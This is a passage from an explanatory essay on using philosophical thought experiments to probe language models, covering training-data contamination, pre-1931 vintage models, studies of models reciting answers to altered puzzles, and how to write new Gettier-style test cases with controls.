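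They found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the questions in a set of harder problems from the website CodeForces. They consider these figures lower bounds. They then tested the filters that developers commonly use to clean their data on these duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. All the filters combined removed about 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

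Spiesberger and colleagues then tested how duplicates affect a model's scores. They split MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories, in half and trained Olmo 3 further on rewritten versions of one half. The model solved 66% of the problems before this training and about 86 to 88% afterwards. It did equally well on the other half, which it had not been trained on in any form. Training on exact copies had much the same effect, while training on texts that merely resembled the problems made almost no difference.

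A more realistic version of the experiment put four rewritten copies of each problem into a set of 10,000 training examples. All three models tested scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the benchmark than after the same training without the copies. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without the copies got worse.

If philosophical cases behave the same way, a model trained on many retold Gettier stories may do better on a Gettier story that was not in its training data, even in paraphrase. It is debatable whether this counts as contamination, since a student who gets better at new problems by practising on similar ones has normally learned something. Spiesberger and colleagues call the effect shallow because training on the MuSR stories did not help with a separate set of detective puzzles. That is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because Olmo 3 scored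 close to chance on those puzzles both before and after the training. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises did raise the score on another programming test, from 55% to 67%.

These experiments used problems that take several steps to solve, so they can't show how easily a model picks up a philosophical verdict. A short verdict should, however, be easier to absorb from commentary than the solution to a programming problem.

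So a failed completion test does not clear a case. Some invented numbers give an idea of how little it changes. Say a researcher is 95% sure that a model has met the coin story in some form, and that 30% of the models that have met it could reproduce Gettier's wording. If the model fails the test, the probability that it has met the story is

(0.95 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05) ≈ 0.93.

The other string-matching methods have the same weakness. Spiesberger and colleagues expect memory tests based on string matching to miss semantic duplicates, and they prefer to search open data for these duplicates by meaning.

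### Models that are older than the case

Another way to rule out exposure is to use a case that is newer than the model. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which tests models on recently published text, notes that publication dates and training cutoffs may be incomplete, that a model may have seen an earlier copy of the same content, and that newer models may train on the test texts once they are public. A tester can avoid some of these problems by writing a case and keeping it offline, but the new case can still be a semantic duplicate of an old one.

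The other option is to keep the famous case and use a vintage model, one trained only on text older than the case. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented talkie-1930-13b in *Introducing talkie*. It was the largest vintage model they knew of at the time. They trained its 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation, but on modern web pages. The developers' download page, talkie-lm, offers the twin for controlled comparisons between vintage and modern models.

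A researcher could test directly for recitation by giving both models Gettier's stories, the fake barns, Twin Earth and the Gödel story, along with new stories of the same kinds. The four famous cases all appeared decades after 1930, so talkie should have read none of them, while the twin has very probably read about all four.

Suppose that the twin gives the expected verdict on 70% of the new stories and talkie on 55%. The difference of 15 points reflects whatever makes the twin better at such questions in general. If the twin then scores 90% on the famous cases and talkie 60%, the gap there is 30 points, and the additional 15 points would be an estimate of what the twin gains from having read about those particular cases. (The estimate would probably be too low, because the retold cases that the twin has read may help it with the new stories as well.)

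If talkie answered that Smith doesn't know in the original coin story but does know when Jones gets the job, it could hardly have copied that pattern from epistemologists. Its answer about the fake barns, a divergence case, would be especially interesting, because talkie learned the word "know" without exposure to Goldman's work.

No one appears to have published a run of this experiment as of October 2026. The closest test that Levine and colleagues report is of programming in Python, which did not exist in 1930. They showed vintage models and their modern counterparts a few example programs and asked for new ones. The vintage models did far worse. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example, such as changing an addition to a subtraction to decode a message that the example had encoded. With philosophical cases, a vintage model would at least start with the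 right vocabulary.

A cutoff date rules out a case only if nobody described a similar one earlier, and Bertrand Russell described one like Gettier's in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). In Russell's example, a man believes that the late Prime Minister's surname began with a B. The belief is true, because the late Prime Minister was Campbell-Bannerman, but the man holds it because he wrongly thinks it was Balfour. Russell says that this would not count as knowledge. Talkie's training data may include that passage, and perhaps some discussion of it. However, there was no large literature on such cases before 1931, and a model could hardly have learned from Russell what to say about Gettier's case of the man with ten coins in his pocket.

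### Leaks, misprints and modern teachers

Later text can get into an old collection in several ways. A book from 1925 may carry a preface from a 1960 edition, a library catalogue may list the wrong date, and editors add footnotes long after a text was written (The Decoder, *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*). Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to remove documents with anachronisms, but it missed some. They report that an earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal legislation, and one of their captions says the same of the 13-billion version. The larger model also contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

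Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured the leakage with questions about historical events. The conversational version of talkie showed some real knowledge of 0.9% of the events after its cutoff, or about nine out of 1,025, and gave the right year for none of those. These figures may understate the leakage, because a model can have read a text without being able to answer questions about it. The same model could say something correct about only 53% of the events before its cutoff, which its training data presumably covered much better.

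Luo and colleagues also built a vintage model, TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They traced two of its leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a dating error. For journals and other series, the catalogue sometimes gave the year in which the series began, so later volumes passed the filter. This error is a problem for anyone testing models on philosophical cases. A filter for talkie's cutoff with the same fault would admit Goldman's paper on the barns, because the *Journal of Philosophy* began in 1904, but would exclude Gettier's paper, because *Analysis* began in 1933.

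It is unclear whether talkie's filter has the same fault, and outsiders could not check when talkie was released. In a blog post on the launch, *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) noted that the models were free to use and hoped that the developers would release the training data later. Luo and colleagues have released their datasets along with TypewriterLM, so a researcher could search them for a leaked case, or for Russell's Prime Minister. Without talkie's training data, a researcher would have to rely on completion tests and questions about sources.

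Another handicap is the quality of the text, which software transcribed from scanned pages, often badly. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Modern transcription systems make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which is worse for this purpose than a misprint.

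Post-training also brings in modern influence. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, its developers first trained it on question-and-answer pairs drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate talkie's answers, and trained talkie on conversations with another, Claude Opus 4.6. They concede that this inevitably affects how talkie behaves. After this process, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in bulleted lists. Nothing suggests that talkie learned any epistemology from Claude, but a judge whose training data included Gettier could reward answers that match the textbook verdict, even if nobody intended it.

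A researcher can avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities that the base model assigns to "Smith knew" and "Smith did not know" as continuations of the story, but base models are harder to get answers from. In the test with historical events, talkie's base version gave a fully correct answer for 3% of the events before its cutoff, compared with 35% for the conversational version. Luo and colleagues tried a stricter kind of post-training, in which TypewriterLM's example answers could contain only words from a passage published before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Claude still wrote the questions for the first thousand examples.

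The most serious limit of vintage models is probably that they are not very capable. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a description, talkie scored 50%. That is about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with roughly an eighth as many parameters. Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, scored 66%, and guessing would give 25%. Levine and colleagues found that talkie also did worse on average than its twin, although removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

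So if talkie got the coin story wrong, it might have failed to follow who had which coins. The experiment would need control questions as complicated as the famous cases but with undisputed answers, and a researcher should set aside any kind of story on which talkie fails the controls. Modern prose may add to the difficulty. When Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions in the style of around 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, though talkie's hardly changed. Levine and colleagues planned a larger model, comparable to GPT-3, for the summer of 2026. It would help if it follows complicated stories more reliably.

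### Taking the literature out, or putting it in

Even with perfect data, talkie and its twin differ in much more than philosophy. The twin has read ninety more years of everyday English, and people may use "know" or "person" somewhat differently now. A cleaner comparison would use two models trained on the same modern text, with the thought experiments and everything written about them removed from one copy. That material is hard to remove. A filter that looks for "Gettier" would miss pages that retell his story without his name, and the common filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried caught very few reworded duplicates. A filter broad enough to catch such retellings might also remove ordinary discussions of luck and evidence, from which a model could have learned the everyday concept of knowledge.

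It is easier to add the literature to a model's training data, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with rewritten test problems. A researcher could train one copy of talkie on Gettier's paper, another only on commentary that reports the verdict, and a third on unrelated philosophy of the same length. All three would then judge the coin story, its flipped variant and some new stories. If the copy trained on commentary began to deny that Smith knows even when Jones gets the job, it would be reciting a verdict from a known source, and a completion test on Gettier's text would presumably miss this. The experiment would also measure how often a reciting model gets a flipped variant right, which researchers otherwise have to guess.

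## What do models do when a famous problem is altered so that its known answer is wrong?

Models often give the old answer. In several experiments, they solved nearly all of the famous problems but far fewer of the altered ones, in one case fewer than a third. Other models did much better, and models that reason step by step before answering usually made the mistake less often. Most of these experiments used puzzles and riddles rather than philosophical cases.

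A model that gives the old answer to an altered problem may have recited it from memory, but it may also have been unable to solve the new version, or have treated the change as a misprint and answered the original question.

A model's wrong answer can suggest where the error came from. In a well-known puzzle, 100 people walk past a row of 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one, and so on. At the end, ten lockers are open. If only the first two people walk past, the answer is 50. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, report that Google's Gemini answered 10 to both versions. Gemini is unlikely to have reached 10 in the altered version just by miscounting.

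When a model fails an altered problem, a researcher can also move the problem into an unfamiliar setting. If the model then succeeds, the familiar wording probably caused its first failure, but if it fails again, it may be unable to solve the problem.

### Hard puzzles made easy

Malek and colleagues collected 97 puzzles that are common on the internet and edited each one by hand until its answer was obvious. In one of the originals, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The problem is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting changes the difference between the numbers of any two colours by either zero or three, so two colours can both disappear only if their starting numbers differ by a multiple of three. Here the differences are two and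 four. The edited version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, after which all of them are maroon.

Ten models attempted both versions, and four people marked the answers. Every model did worse on the easy versions. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5% and OpenAI's GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers), did best on the easy versions, but still fell from 87.6% to 74.2%.

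The markers also checked eight models' solutions for material that belonged to the original puzzle but not to the easy one. They left out o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which often gave only an answer. They found such material in 34 to 80 of the 97 solutions, depending on the model. Between 14 and 40 solutions per model were wrong and almost identical to the original puzzle's solution.

The Linda problem from psychology describes a politically active philosophy graduate and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The correct answer is bank teller, since two things can't be more probable together than one of them alone. An easier version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. OpenAI's o1 named the problem and its inventors,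 gave the two options from "the classic form", explained the fallacy and incorrectly answered that she is a bank teller.

On the altered chameleon problem, o1 reached the right answer by applying the original's argument about remainders to the new numbers. It found that the contradiction had disappeared and concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon. It never mentioned the simpler argument that the purple and yellow ones could pair off. The method came from the original, but the answer depended on the new numbers, so o1 was not reciting. Similarly, a model that has learned the epistemologists' rule about luck and applies it to each new story is using a learned method rather than reciting an answer.

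In one case, given a puzzle about socks, o1 copied the solution to an unrelated puzzle that also involved socks, rather than the solution to the original version.

For 64 of the puzzles, all with numerical or multiple-choice answers, Malek and colleagues added a third version that put the easy puzzle in a new setting. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two teams met, both switched to the third team. Language models wrote most of these versions, and the researchers checked and sometimes edited them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

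| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better on the easy puzzles in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points. A new setting would not have helped if they had failed only because they could not solve the puzzles, so the familiar wording seems to have caused some of the failures. It did not cause all of them, since GPT-4o still missed 48% of the puzzles in the new setting. Some of those failures may come from inability, but a model might also recognise the chameleon puzzle when it is retold with football fans.

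A rough calculation gives an idea of how often the models recited. Assume that a model recites on a share r of the easy puzzles and is then always wrong, and that on the rest it is right as often as in the new setting. Then

accuracy with the familiar wording = (1 − r) × accuracy in the new setting.

For GPT-4o, r = 1 − 33/52, or about 37%. For o1 it is about 15%, and for o3 about 6%. The markers' counts on the full set of 97 are broadly similar, with 32% of GPT-4o's solutions and 23% of o1's both wrong and almost identical to the original solution. These models appear to have recited on a minority of the puzzles, so a tester who catches a model reciting on one famous case can't assume that it will recite on the next.

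The way the researchers selected the puzzles distorts these figures. They told the people who wrote the easy versions to try each one on large models, and to edit it again if the models did not fall back on the original solution. Models would therefore fail less often on an arbitrary flipped puzzle than the scores on the easy versions suggest. The researchers kept a version in a new setting only if the model that wrote it could also solve it, which raises those scores. Part of the difference between the two could come from this selection, and for o3 the whole difference amounts to about three puzzles. A fairer test would put both versions through the same filter. However, selection can't explain solutions like the one about Linda, because o1 reproduced the options of a problem that nobody had given it.

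### Riddles without their trick

A cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. How is this possible? The usual answer is that his horse is named Sunday. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 riddles of this kind by changing a few words in each. In the altered version of this one, the cowboy rides out on Monday, as expected after a one-night stay.

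Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, and 100 adults at Princeton answered six items each. On average, the models got 84.9% of the riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick.

The human results show that most people can handle the altered riddles. The researchers could also control for contamination more easily in people. They discarded eight answers from participants who were already familiar with the riddle, but a model's output is not a reliable guide to what was in its training data.

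Someone who asks how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday seems to want more than the obvious answer, so it may have been reasonable for the models to look for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that it may be rational to expect a trick if questions that sound like riddles nearly always contain one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether the question required a trick. A model could also get credit for a trick that worked, such as answering that the horse was named Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday.

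To test whether memorisation was responsible, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle's words and scored how closely its continuation matched the rest. When a model recalled a riddle better, it was more likely to solve that riddle and less likely to solve the altered version. For each standard deviation increase in recall, the odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high and the odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. From a starting chance of 50%, this is a rise to about 59% on the original and a fall to about 43% on the altered version.

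These effects are modest, but they run in opposite directions, which is hard to explain unless models are reciting known answers. If some riddles were simply easier to understand, models should have done better on both versions of them.

Memorisation did not determine the outcome, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word, the highest rate of any model, and both solved nearly all the originals. On the altered riddles, the researchers' estimates were 30.1% for Claude and 91.1% for Gemini, the lowest and the highest of the nine. The two models seem to have been about equally contaminated, but only one regularly based its answers on the old riddles.

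The study does not establish why the models differed. Fascendini and colleagues say that no model used extended reasoning, but they switched it off by hand only for Qwen3.5 and left the others on their default settings. If Gemini's default included some reasoning before the answer, that might account for part of its lead. The researchers also told the models to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, which left little room for a model to correct itself.

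### Does reasoning help, and is the problem getting smaller?

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, tested reasoning and non-reasoning models on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. They describe the leading models' accuracy on the originals as near-perfect. On the altered versions, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five smaller open models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%.

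The researchers paired a "thinking" model with a "non-thinking" one from each of three companies. The largest difference was at OpenAI, where o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. For Google's pair the figures were 33 and 18, and for Anthropic's 37 and 25. It is unclear how much of these differences came from reasoning, because the models in each pair also differed in other ways. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, is a later model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

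Some of the altered puzzles are questionable. In a classic problem, three ants on the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that at least two collide is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so the official answer is zero. Models answered 3/4, and one wrote that it had read the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". A careful human reader might read it that way too. In another item, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without a bridge and without wetting its fur, and the official answer is that the dog is bald.

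Other mistakes can't be excused in this way. In a riddle about three dangerous rooms, the safest room is the one with lions that have not eaten for three years, because they must be dead. When the researchers changed three years to three days, one model still chose the room with the lions and wrote that they "cannot survive that long without food or water".

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told models to read the problem twice, make no unstated assumptions and use no memorised solutions. These instructions raised the accuracy of the five open models by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points, but most of their errors remained, and the best of the five got only 56.4% right.

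Comparing Gemini 2.0 Flash with its Thinking variant comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. In the results from Malek and colleagues, Flash scored 53% on the easy puzzles and 70% on the same puzzles in a new setting, while the Thinking variant scored 36% and 48%. By the formula for r, both models recited on about a quarter of the easy puzzles. On these figures, the Thinking variant was worse at easy problems in general but no more likely to recite.

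Reasoning can also lead a model to override what a problem states. In Fibonacci's rabbit problem, a pair of rabbits multiplies month after month. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an altered version in which the pair is permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits never changes. A non-reasoning model gave that answer. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and produced the usual Fibonacci growth.

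Models also make this kind of mistake when there is no famous problem to remember. *BrainBench* (2026) includes questions about errands within walking distance that require bringing something along, such as a car that needs washing. Models averaged 40% correct in this category. The study attributes the errors to walking being the right answer to most similar-sounding questions, and to the models failing to use what they know about car washes. Removing famous names and settings from a test would not prevent such errors.

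Whether the problem is shrinking depends on which models are compared. On Malek and colleagues' 97 puzzles, scores fell from the original to the easy version by 56 points for GPT-4o, 27 for o1 and 13 for o3. Among Google's models, they fell by 62 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Progress has been rapid, mostly in models that reason before answering.

Progress on the altered riddles is less consistent. Gemini's score rose from 48.3% with version 2.5 Pro to 91.1% with 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.4 scored 43.5%, slightly below GPT-4.1's 46.6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 61.6%, twice as high as the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models are not reliably better at these riddles when they answer without extended reasoning. None of these studies includes a model released in the second half of 2026.

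Future improvements will also be harder to interpret, because Malek and colleagues published their easy puzzles and later models may have trained on them. A model that answers "50" to the puzzle with two people and 100 lockers could have memorized the new answer.

### From puzzles to verdicts

Experiments on medical ethics come closer to testing models' concepts. In 2025, Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang published a study of altered puzzles and ethics cases. In one case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, and the usual question is whether the doctors may override them. The researchers changed the story so that the parents had already consented. Many models still recommended overriding the refusal.

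The Mount Sinai researchers also altered the riddle about a surgeon who says of an injured boy, "he's my son", although the boy's father was in the accident with him. The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In the altered version, the surgeon is explicitly the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother. The researchers report no rates for either case, so the examples show that commercial models made these mistakes but not how often.

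*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that models did worse on medical exam questions that depart from the patterns in medical texts than on conventional ones. It attributes this to the Einstellung effect, the tendency to stick to a familiar approach when a problem needs a different one.

The transfusion case shows a useful way to alter a moral thought experiment. People disagree about when doctors may override parents' refusal, but in the altered version the parents never refused, so the conflict is gone and the answer is undisputed. One could alter a trolley dilemma in the same way by making the five people on the main track already dead. Diverting the trolley would then kill someone without saving anyone.

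Changing the numbers in the chameleon puzzle makes its original answer provably wrong. It is harder to find such an edit for thought experiments about concepts such as knowledge. In the version of the coin story where Jones gets the job, a respondent can still defensibly deny that Smith knows, because nobody can know a hiring decision in advance. A study that scored every unchanged verdict as recitation would count such respondents as failures.

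Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the same altered story to people, as Fascendini and colleagues did with their riddles. If 95% of people say that Smith knows in the altered version, a model's denial needs a special explanation. If only 60% say so, the edit was too weak for a good test. Researchers can also choose edits that leave less room for doubt, such as having Smith read the signed contract before he forms his belief.

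Recitation is also harder to detect with yes-or-no questions. When a model says that ten lockers are open, the specific number suggests that it is repeating the answer to the original puzzle. "Smith does not know" is much less distinctive, since a model that is reluctant to credit anyone with knowledge would say the same. The version in a new setting therefore matters more for concept probes than for puzzles. Suppose a model says that the person knows in 85% of altered stories with new settings but only 60% of the same stories in their famous wording. The famous wording has then made a difference, and by the formula for r the model recited the original answer in about 29% of the stories that used that wording. If the model says that the person knows 60% of the time in both versions, it is probably just cautious.

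A model's explanation can also help show which problem it solved. Malek's markers could tell that o1 was solving the wrong problem because it discussed options that were not in the question. Likewise, if a model answers that Smith doesn't know, and its reason is that "Jones did not get the job", it has used a fact from Gettier's story instead of the one in the prompt. If its reason is that hiring decisions are too uncertain to know, it may have read the prompt correctly.

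The models treated the riddle-like questions as tricks because they sounded like riddles. This suggests that a model might also deny knowledge in any short story about somebody's belief that ends with "Does she know?", including one it has never seen, because in philosophy the answer is very often no. Flipping a particular case would not detect this. A researcher can check for it by including stories in the same style in which the person plainly does know, such as the one about the woman and the working clock. A model that denies knowledge there too may be responding to the format of the question.

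## How is a new case built that tests the same concept?

Researchers write new variants of famous cases because a model cannot have memorised the verdict on a story that nobody has told before. They identify the features that make the original the kind of case it is, choose a setting that philosophers have not used, and tell the new story without the term being tested. They then write control versions, each with one feature changed. Finally, people check that the features are present and give their own verdicts.

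### The structural recipe

A structural recipe lists the features that define a type of case. *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems* (Zagzebski, 1994) gives one for Gettier cases, almost as a set of instructions. The case starts with a belief that has enough justification for knowledge but is false through bad luck. An unrelated piece of good luck is then added that makes the belief true, while the person's evidence stays the same.

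In one of Linda Zagzebski's examples, Mary looks into a dim living room and takes the man in her husband's usual chair to be her husband. The man is her husband's brother, who Mary has strong reason to believe is in Australia. Her husband is also in the room, but on the other side, out of her sight. Mary's belief that her husband is in the living room is true, and she formed it the same way she has many times before when she was right. But she would have believed the same thing if her husband had been out.

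People may still attribute knowledge when a new case follows the recipe for a Gettier case. *Knowledge Judgments in “Gettier” Cases* (Turri, 2014) describes an experiment by Turri and two colleagues. Each participant read one of seven versions of a story in which Emma buys a stone from a diamond display, puts it in her pocket and leaves the shop. In one version, the stone is a real diamond and a thief tries to steal it but fails. More than 80% of participants said that Emma knew there was a diamond in her pocket, about as many as when there was no thief.

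In another version, the stone is a fake and the thief succeeds, but Emma's grandmother long ago sewed a real diamond into the pocket. Fewer than 20% of participants said that Emma knew, about the same share as when the stone was a fake and nothing else happened. Some philosophers would count both versions as Gettier cases, so Turri considers the category useless for predicting what people will say.

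A recipe for a concept probe therefore has to be more specific than "justified and true by luck". To get a clear verdict from people, whoever writes the case should make the evidence misleading from the start and make the belief true through something quite different from what the person in the case has in mind. The fake barn case has neither feature. Zagzebski counts it as an example of her pattern, but Turri reports that 83% of participants in one study said that a woman looking at the only real barn among façades knows it is a barn and should tell her son so. A Korean article, *Gettier Cases and Gettier-Style Epistemic Luck* (2015), argues that Zagzebski's recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing Gettier cases.

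In another essay, Turri gives a different recipe, in which the person has a justified false belief and deduces something true from it. Gettier's own stories fit both recipes, but Zagzebski's story about Dr Jones fits only Zagzebski's own. Jones concludes from a patient's symptoms and high antibody levels that he has virus X. An unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection. Her diagnosis is still true, because the patient has just caught virus X again, too recently for it to have had any effect. All of Jones's evidence is true, and she does not deduce her diagnosis from a false belief. A model that had learned only that knowledge can't be based on a false belief might say that Jones knows, while a model that had learned to look for luck would probably say that she doesn't.

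A new Twin Earth case needs two things with the same appearance and use but different underlying natures, and it has to specify which of them our word was originally used for. Suppose that the trees on a remote island have the same leaves, bark and timber as the trees at home that people call "oaks". Genetic tests then reveal that the island trees descend from grasses and that the trees at home do not. On Putnam's account, the island trees are not oaks. In one control, the island trees share the ancestry of the trees at home, so they are oaks. In another, there is no island, and the trees at home turn out to descend from grasses. They are still oaks, because people were only wrong about their ancestry.

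### Setting and wording

New names and places do not help much if the plot is familiar. In *Models of Philosophical Thought Experimentation*, Tapsell (2014) describes a walker who sees what look like kangaroos in an Australian paddock. They are robots, but real kangaroos are standing behind a huge rock. The plot is the same as in Mary's living room, even if the robots are new, because a lookalike is in view and the real thing is hidden nearby. The case also reuses the familiar name Smith for the walker. An author can avoid repeating old plots by first listing the devices that philosophers have already used, such as lookalikes, stopped clocks and rented cars.

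Tapsell does avoid mentioning knowledge in the description. Gettier stated his verdict in the story, and Turri also criticises him for phrases that prepare readers for it, such as "totally ignorant". An author testing "knows" should leave out "luckily" and "by sheer coincidence", which suggest that the person doesn't know, and verbs such as "realised" and "noticed", which imply that the person does. The author can use "concluded" or "believed" instead, because neither verb indicates whether the person knows.

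*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how writers of moral vignettes mark the important features for the reader. They use verbs such as "steal", "lie" and "save", leave out everything irrelevant, and end with a forced choice. Readers also expect whatever a writer mentions to matter. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) had a language model write its dilemmas and told it not to use terms directly related to the moral principles under test or mention that the story was a moral dilemma. A test of the concept of knowledge could likewise avoid saying that it is a thought experiment.

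### A worked example

The following story uses the Gettier recipe in a setting without cars, coins or barns.

> Ines buys a shawl at a house sale. She can't tell by sight or touch which fibres it contains, so she cuts a few threads from the fringe and posts them to a textile laboratory that has tested fibres for her for ten years without a mistake. She receives a letter giving the result as silk. From the letter alone, Ines concludes that there is silk in the shawl. A clerk at the laboratory had put another customer's result in her envelope. The shawl and its fringe are cotton, except for some silk thread that a previous owner used to mend a tear in the shawl.

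The question is whether Ines knew on Thursday evening that there was silk in the shawl or only believed it. She should count as only believing it. Her evidence was good, since the laboratory had always been right, but because of the clerk's mistake, the result had nothing to do with her shawl. Her belief was true because of the mending thread, which was a separate accident. She would have believed the same thing if the previous owner had used cotton thread.

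This verdict means little without controls. The table lists four controls, with the change to the story, whether the shawl contains silk, and the correct verdict for each.

| Version | Change to the story | Silk in the shawl? | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | None | Yes | Only believes |
| Sound evidence | The clerk sends Ines her own result, and the fringe is silk | Yes | Knows |
| False belief | The previous owner used cotton thread | No | Only believes |
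| Near miss | As with sound evidence, but the clerk first picks up another customer's result and corrects the mistake before sealing the envelope | Yes | Knows |
| Guess | Ines sends no threads and concludes from the shawl's colour that there is silk in it | Yes | Only believes |

In the version with sound evidence, Ines knows there is silk in the shawl because the laboratory tested her threads and they were silk. This version keeps the silk mend, so it contains the same irrelevant fact about a previous owner as the lucky version. The false-belief version differs from the lucky one by a single word. In it the shawl contains no silk, so Ines can't know that it does, and epistemologists and ordinary speakers should agree.

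The near-miss version resembles the diamond story in which the thief fails. It mentions another customer's result, so it can reveal a model that denies knowledge whenever a story contains a mix-up. Some philosophers treat failed threats to knowledge like fake-barn cases, so human judgments are especially important for this version.

Simple shortcuts fail on these five versions. A model that always denies knowledge gets three right, and one that always grants it gets two. A model that looks only at whether the belief is true gets three, as does one that looks only at whether the evidence is good. A model that calls every justified true belief knowledge, following the definition Gettier attacked, gets four right and misses only the lucky version. So only the lucky version tests whether a model is sensitive to luck, and the controls make it possible to interpret the model's answer to that version.

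### What the story leaves open

An author can't describe a case completely, and some of the missing details may change the verdict. *Thought experiments and the problem of deviant realizations* (Grundmann and Horvath, 2014) discusses this problem, which the philosopher Timothy Williamson raised in 2007. In the paper's example, Smith has seen Jones drive a Ford to work and remembers that Jones always drove one. Smith infers that someone in his office owns a Ford. Jones has in fact sold his car and now drives a rented Ford, but Smith's belief is still true because Brown, who also works in the office, owns one. The textbook verdict is that Smith has a justified true belief but not knowledge.

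Philosophers use the term "deviant realisation" for a way of filling in a story that keeps every sentence true but makes the standard verdict wrong. Saint-Germier's *Getting Gettier Straight* gives two examples. In the first, Brown, who never lies, has told Smith that he owns a Ford, so Smith does know that someone in his office owns one. In the second, Smith took LSD before work and remembers that it has given him hallucinations and false memories in the past. He then loses his justification, and the case no longer threatens the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

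If a model fills in a story's missing details differently from the researcher, it may apply the concept correctly and still give an unexpected verdict. Williamson thought that any list of details to exclude would probably be incomplete. Grundmann and Horvath reply that a list is unnecessary, because added details can spoil a Gettier story in only two ways, by leaving the person without a justified true belief or by giving the person knowledge.

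They close the first gap by stating outright that Smith's belief is justified and true. To close the second, they say that he infers it only from his belief about Jones, that this inference is his only justification at the time, and that if he knows, he knows only because of the facts described. The repaired description is about 130 words long, up from about 70. It still had a gap, because Smith can't infer anything about his office unless he also believes that Jones is in it. An erratum by Grundmann and Horvath (2014) adds that belief.

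These additions could give away the answer. Grundmann and Horvath defend the clause beginning "if Smith knows" by arguing that it neither states nor implies whether he does. That is enough for their purpose of getting the argument's logic right. But a model may also respond to style, and words like "justifiedly" and "at time t" seldom occur together outside epistemology. The repaired description also states that Smith's first belief was false, which points the model to the textbook explanation.

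Long stipulations may also make people read a story less naturally. Saint-Germier argues that readers fill most of the gaps themselves. He draws on a theory from linguistics that people assume whatever a speaker leaves out isn't there, and take a simple description to refer to a typical situation. Someone who reads about Smith and the Ford therefore assumes, without training in epistemology, that Smith has taken no LSD and has heard nothing from Brown. On the same theory, unusual wording suggests an unusual situation, and long-winded wording can stop readers from filling in the typical details. So a sentence meant to exclude a strange reading might make readers look for one.

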